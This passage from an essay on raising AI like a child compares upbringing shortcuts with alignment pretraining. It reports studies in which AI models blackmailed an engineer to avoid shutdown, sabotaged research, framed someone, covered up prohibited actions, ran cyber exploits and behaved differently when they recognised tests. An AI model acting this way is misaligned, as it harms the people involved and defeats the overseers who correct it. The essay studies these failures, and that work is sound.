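Merging copies during childhood, by contrast, could leave an agent with conflicting commitments. One copy might promise a carer to keep a secret in the same hour that another promises someone else to hide nothing, and the merged agent would remember making both promises. People have conflicting loyalties too, but they usually take them on one at a time, and know about the first when they accept the second. A single past was meant to make an agent safer by giving it one set of commitments. Merging a hundred simultaneous pasts would bring back a milder form of the problem that pretrained models have because they learn from many authors who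 disagree.

The disagreements might be small, since the copies would start each day with the same character. But in the digital twin experiments, Pak's machines formed quite different attachments despite having the same learning rules and surroundings, and so did McGraw's fish. Those agents started with different random weights, so identical copies should stay more alike, at least at first. Nobody has measured how long the similarity would last in agents with social drives.

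Copies would also need other people less. According to Stinson, an AI that relies on human labour, for instance to keep its servers and networks running, has to understand our goals and values to secure our cooperation. Children also depend on others, which is presumably one reason they learn to get along with them. A hundred copies could help each other with homework, keep each other company and agree about nearly everything. Ana presents independence from people as an advantage when she describes her self-sufficient society of digients. But if we rely on social bonds to keep AI safe, people lose much of their influence once the copies no longer need them.

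A successful upbringing could also cause problems for the developer. The company that rejects Ana's digients wants "superintelligent products" and objects that years of attention have encouraged the digients to think of themselves as persons. A developer could easily copy such an agent a million times, but each copy might reasonably expect to be treated as more than a product.

### Outside the human range

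If Byrnes is right that no real agent will fall within the human range in every respect, the easy form of the human-case argument fails even for a slow upbringing. Designers would need the harder form, and would have to show which departures from the human pattern are harmless.

This makes shortcuts look slightly better. A developer who speeds up a childhood isn't giving up the easy argument, since it was never available. But each shortcut makes the harder argument more difficult to make, because someone would have to show that a mind stays kind after living through years overnight, or after merging with ninety-nine others, and no human example can help with either. Greater ability adds more uncertainty. Byrnes sees no obvious connection between intelligence and good character among people, and cites the mathematician Emmy Noether as admirable and the physicist William Shockley as the opposite.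 Even if there were a connection, he would be hesitant to extrapolate it far beyond the human range.

Speed also affects how long childhood influences a brain-like agent, since the agent would keep learning as an adult. A person takes decades to accumulate as much experience in adulthood as in childhood. An agent running at a thousand times human speed would accumulate nineteen years of adult experience in a week. A hundred copies running at human speed and merging what they learned would accumulate twenty years of it in 73 days.

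If later experience overrides childhood, cutting corners in the upbringing does less harm, but the upbringing is also worth less. Achille's networks, which recovered quickly after training on upside-down pictures, fit this view. But the upbringing could still matter a great deal, at least during the agent's first week on its own. If the agent did something irreversible or rewrote itself that week, as Byrnes fears it might, it would be acting on the values it had when its upbringing ended.

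One of Jilk's co-authors on the 2017 paper about raising brain-like AI has moved further from the human-case argument. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, the co-author still endorses much of the paper's logic but rejects its rather optimistic conclusions, describing them as a compromise with the other authors even at the time. The co-author now finds the comparison with humans useful largely as a warning. Humans pursue goals, deceive each other and are sometimes dangerous in proportion to their abilities, so people who think of AI as human-like may understand the danger better.

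The co-author's explanation of atrocities is especially relevant to fast or copied agents. Psychopaths may help start atrocities, but ordinary people with normal social instincts then persuade themselves that the victims deserve it, or go along because resisting would endanger their families. Human instincts therefore don't guarantee decency, which also depends on the surrounding society. A reply to the co-author points out that a language model has no peer group to pressure it. A hundred copies would form a peer group, however, and they would all share the same weaknesses. A single agent running a thousand times faster than everyone else would be almost alone, because it would do days' worth of thinking before any human friend could object.

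### Which benefits would survive?

In the table, "parallel copies" means copies that merge during childhood, since copying an adult doesn't affect its upbringing. The judgements about speed are based on an upbringing at about a thousand times real time.

| Claimed benefit | Serial speed-up | Simulated worlds | Parallel copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded understanding | **Likely kept.** The agent goes through the same steps in the same order. | **Likely kept.** Networks learned to recognise objects from simulated views, although touch and soft materials remain weak. | **Likely kept.** Copies can handle different objects at the same time and share what they learn. |
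| Social bonds | **Unknown.** The agent could see people every day of its life, but they would know it for less than a year. | **Unknown.** Artificial fish preferred familiar company, but nobody has shown that an agent's attachment would extend to real people. | **Likely lost.** Many short acquaintances don't add up to a long relationship, and copies can rely on each other. |
| Gradual growth under supervision | **Likely lost** unless developers pause often. The agent ages almost two years overnight. | **Likely kept.** Developers can inspect, pause and restore the agent, provided that they also correct it. | **Unknown.** Carers can watch each copy, but the merged agent may behave like none of them. |
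| One continuous history | **Likely kept.** Events still happen in order to one agent. | **Likely kept.** A simulated past can be just as continuous as a real one. | **Likely lost.** The agent remembers many lives from the same period, possibly with conflicting commitments. |
| Human-case argument | **Unknown.** Speed need not change how the agent develops, but no human has lived among people a thousand times slower. | **Likely lost.** No human has grown up without a physical body or a real community. | **Likely lost.** No human has merged with copies of themselves. |

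## Could pretraining itself be made more like an upbringing?

Every shortcut so far starts with a childlike agent and tries to speed up its development. A developer could also start with pretraining, which is already fast, and change the training text to include accounts of a childhood or of AIs that behave well. The model would learn from this text during the few months that training already takes.

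### A childhood made of text

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin and colleagues propose rewriting a language model's training text so that it reads like the record of one life. Like Minai, they object to adding values late in training. They expect values to be much harder to separate from knowledge and skills if a model learns them all together.

The rewriting starts by replacing the many points of view in ordinary training text with one. In the rewritten *Moby Dick*, a narrator called "I" mentions reading the novel today, and then the novel begins. The same "I" would read everything else in the collection. Aydin and colleagues hope the model will come to treat this narrator as its normal self.

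Facts would then be presented as experiences. An encyclopedia entry on forestry, for example, might become a story about a kind grandfather who explains how to manage a forest and why people should take care of it. Other passages would put the narrator in conversations as a student, a friend or a relative. The model learns to predict these scripted conversations, including the narrator's own lines, but nobody answers it. Aydin and colleagues don't want live dialogue at the start, because a model has to learn basic language first.

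Finally, the developer orders the text from simple to complex. To learn about honesty, the model would start with simple definitions, go on to historical cases of corruption, and end with hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

The proposal includes no experiments. Other evidence on whether the order of training data matters is mixed. Curricula did little for BabyLM's language models, but showing images in a child-like order made Lu's network rely more on shape. Neither experiment measured the effect on a model's values. The invented life story is also a slightly awkward way to teach honesty, because it gives the model a grandfather it never had.

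### What the rewriting would cost

Adding a sentence about reading *Moby Dick* takes almost no work, because a simple program can do it. Turning encyclopedia entries into conversations takes much more work, and Aydin and colleagues expect existing language models to do it.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running it takes about two. A model that rewrites text has to read each token and write another, which makes four. If the new text is as long as the old,

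rewriting cost ÷ training cost ≈ (4 × teacher's weights) ÷ (6 × student's weights)

where the teacher is the model that rewrites the text and the student is the model that trains on it. A teacher the same size as the student would add about two-thirds to the computing, and a teacher a tenth of the size would add about 7%. The real bill would probably be higher, because chips are less efficient at writing text than at training, but a company could use the rewritten text for several models. The work would also take little extra time, since thousands of copies of the teacher could rewrite different documents at once without waiting for a live person.

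The finished model might be harder to sell. Many customers want a general model they can adapt to their own purposes, and one with firm values might resist adaptation. Aydin and colleagues question how much a product is worth if a simple prompt can subvert it. But firm values would also make a developer's mistakes harder to correct.

The plan relies on a teacher whose values, Aydin and colleagues say, are easy to subvert. They argue that this doesn't matter if nobody attacks the teacher while it writes. That is reasonable, and some of Tang and Yen's students did pick up their teacher's caution. But Aydin and colleagues also expect the values to go deeper in the student than in the teacher, and they support this only with an argument.

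### Documents about well-behaved AIs

A simpler idea is to leave most of the training text alone and add some good examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Other language models wrote these documents in styles such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, and included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

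The team then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was wrong but would help the AI do something like avoid a shutdown or gain resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team based no documents on the other 1,503, so it could test whether the lessons carried over.

| What the model read | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, held-back questions |
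|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples worked much better than silence about AI. The result for the held-back questions also shows that the model hadn't just memorised the right answers. But those questions were of the same general kind, and a model that picks the right answer in a quiz about shutdown might not accept a real one. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for more realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

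All four models then received the same training as assistants. With standing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Oddly, the model that had read extra documents about bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

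Adding the good examples modestly lowered average scores on seven tests of ability, by two to four percentage points. Each full training run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $40,000 at $2 an hour.

### Do the values have to come early?

Aydin and colleagues want a model to be exposed to its values from the first token. The experiment by Tice and colleagues gives little support to that part of their plan. When good examples were added only in the last 1% of training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, the finished assistant chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when examples were included throughout. Before the models were trained as assistants, late examples had changed their behaviour more than early ones.

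If larger models behave the same way, a developer can skip most of the rewriting and still get most of the benefit. Values would then be more like the wrong labels that Achille's networks quickly unlearned than like eyesight, which depends on early experience. This would make it easier for a developer to teach values late, but also for anyone to teach the model different ones afterward.

Instilling values early might still be worthwhile if they lasted better. Tice and colleagues found that good behaviour persisted through harmless further training. But the good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts behaving badly in general. Aydin and colleagues criticise current models for this weakness, among others. The experiment only partly tested their plan, because the synthetic documents described AIs from the outside and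 were only 1% of the text. A whole corpus with one narrator might do better, but nobody has shown this.

### Teaching the reasons

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that the models were mostly treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what AIs tend to do in such stories. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

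The experiments used already pretrained models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Three tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, reduced average misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much training text of this kind, it fell to about 1%.

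Another set of examples did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these, a user described a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the assistant gave careful advice rather than facing the dilemma itself. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

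The part of the work most like pretraining used documents about the constitution and made-up stories about AIs that follow it. Training on a large collection of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the team added about 12,000 stories in which AI characters showed good mental health, for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The stories also described what the characters were thinking. Misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, though many of the stories were about ordinary conversations with users and had nothing to do with blackmail.

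Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. They also noticed that the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods. So a model can learn a good character without fully treating that character as itself. Aydin's single narrator is worth trying because it is meant to close this kind of gap.

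### How far the lessons carry

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, was gloomier. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions their instructions prohibited.

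The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas much like the test carried over poorly to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 that way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Training on advice carried over better and gave the best results in a broader automated audit. Even the better methods didn't work very well, though. After training on the stories and documents, the blackmail rate was still 19%, and the tests covered only the kinds of trouble researchers had thought of.

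Lindsey gives an overall judgement without a failure rate. It still deserves a lot of weight, because it comes from colleagues who examine the same family of models and would presumably be glad to report that the problem was nearly solved.

Later training might undo the improvement if it rewards the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues continued training some of their models with reinforcement learning, and the improvement lasted. But the tasks they chose rewarded harmless behaviour, so this training reinforced what the models had already learned. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. A raised agent could also be rewarded for cheating in its first job, and nobody knows how it would respond either.

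### Is the rest of the childhood still worth paying for?

A developer could conclude from these results that text now supplies the useful part of an upbringing. Three million tokens of ethical advice, about as much as a child hears in five months, changed how Claude acted in situations that looked nothing like the advice. Text can at least imitate two of the five claimed benefits, the continuous history and the early lessons in values. It also needs no carers and adds little to training time.

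Anthropic is already using the idea. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is strengthening its pretraining data to improve alignment. Raising an AI like a child therefore has to compete with pretraining on better data than was used for the models its advocates first criticised.

Advocates can answer that none of these experiments involved an upbringing, because the models had no innate drives, body or relationships. A model that has read about a kind narrator has learned what that narrator would probably say next, while a child with working social instincts is upset when a friend gets hurt, even if there is nothing to say.

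Yudkowsky compares kindness that has no instincts to act on to a detached lever. In a language model, kind stories act instead on the model's habit of continuing a text in character. They clearly have some effect, because the blackmail rate fell. But they might stop working if later training rewards results so heavily that the model no longer relies on imitation. Advocates of drives expect them to last better, because they would keep rewarding kindness throughout the agent's life.

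This answer is right about what the experiments tested. They can't refute the claim that drives and relationships produce sturdier values, and Lindsey's judgement even makes a sturdier source of values look more attractive. But even if the claim is true, an upbringing could still be not worth the effort. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with ordinary training behaves dangerously in 45% of hard cases, one with good reading in 9%, and a raised one in 3%. Good reading, the easier method, already reduces the rate by 36 percentage points, and the upbringing reduces it by only six more. That further reduction would justify years of work only if it prevented most of the disasters, which is possible because disasters may come from the very situations that nobody thought to write stories about.

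### Living a childhood or reading about it

Held and Hein's experiment, in which two kittens saw the same things but only one controlled what they saw, suggests a way to settle the matter. Researchers could raise a small agent with social drives in a simulated home, with human carers, and record everything it saw, heard and did. They could then turn the record into a first-person account, in Aydin's style, and train a second model on it. They could raise a third agent in the same home with the same carers, but without the social drives, and give a fourth ordinary training plus documents about good AIs.

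If the model that read about the childhood treated strangers as well as the agent that lived it did, the useful part would be in the text. A developer could then raise one agent and have every other model read its diary. If the agent with drives outperformed both the reader and the agent without drives, the advocates would have their first direct evidence. If both agents that grew up in the home beat the reader by about the same amount, acting and getting replies would seem to matter more than the drives.

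The four would need similar abilities, since an AI can look safe just because it isn't capable enough to cause trouble. Researchers would also have to raise several of each kind. McGraw's artificial fish varied widely despite their shared upbringing, and Tice and colleagues could train each version of their model only once.

The tests should include situations that never came up in the childhood, such as having power over someone, and a period of further training that rewards cheating. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In one OpenAI study, models that often tried to work out what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Still, models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so tests may rank the four methods correctly even if they get the exact failure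 rates wrong.

Ranking the methods is much easier than showing that any of them is safe. Even if an AI answered all 4,174 of Tice's questions correctly, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about 0.07%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an AI that made a million similar decisions a day would fail about 700 times a day.

Nobody can yet build the drives for this comparison, but researchers could test Aydin's proposal now. They would need an ordinary model, one model for each of the five changes (the narrator, the experiences, the conversations, the order and the early values), and one with all five. Training each of the seven models three times at Tice's scale would take about 420,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $840,000 before the cost of rewriting the text, or about a third of the wages for constant care of one child-like agent. If the model with all five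 changes did no better than one trained on a batch of documents about good AIs late in training, advocates of an upbringing would have to base their argument on the drives, the body and the relationships.
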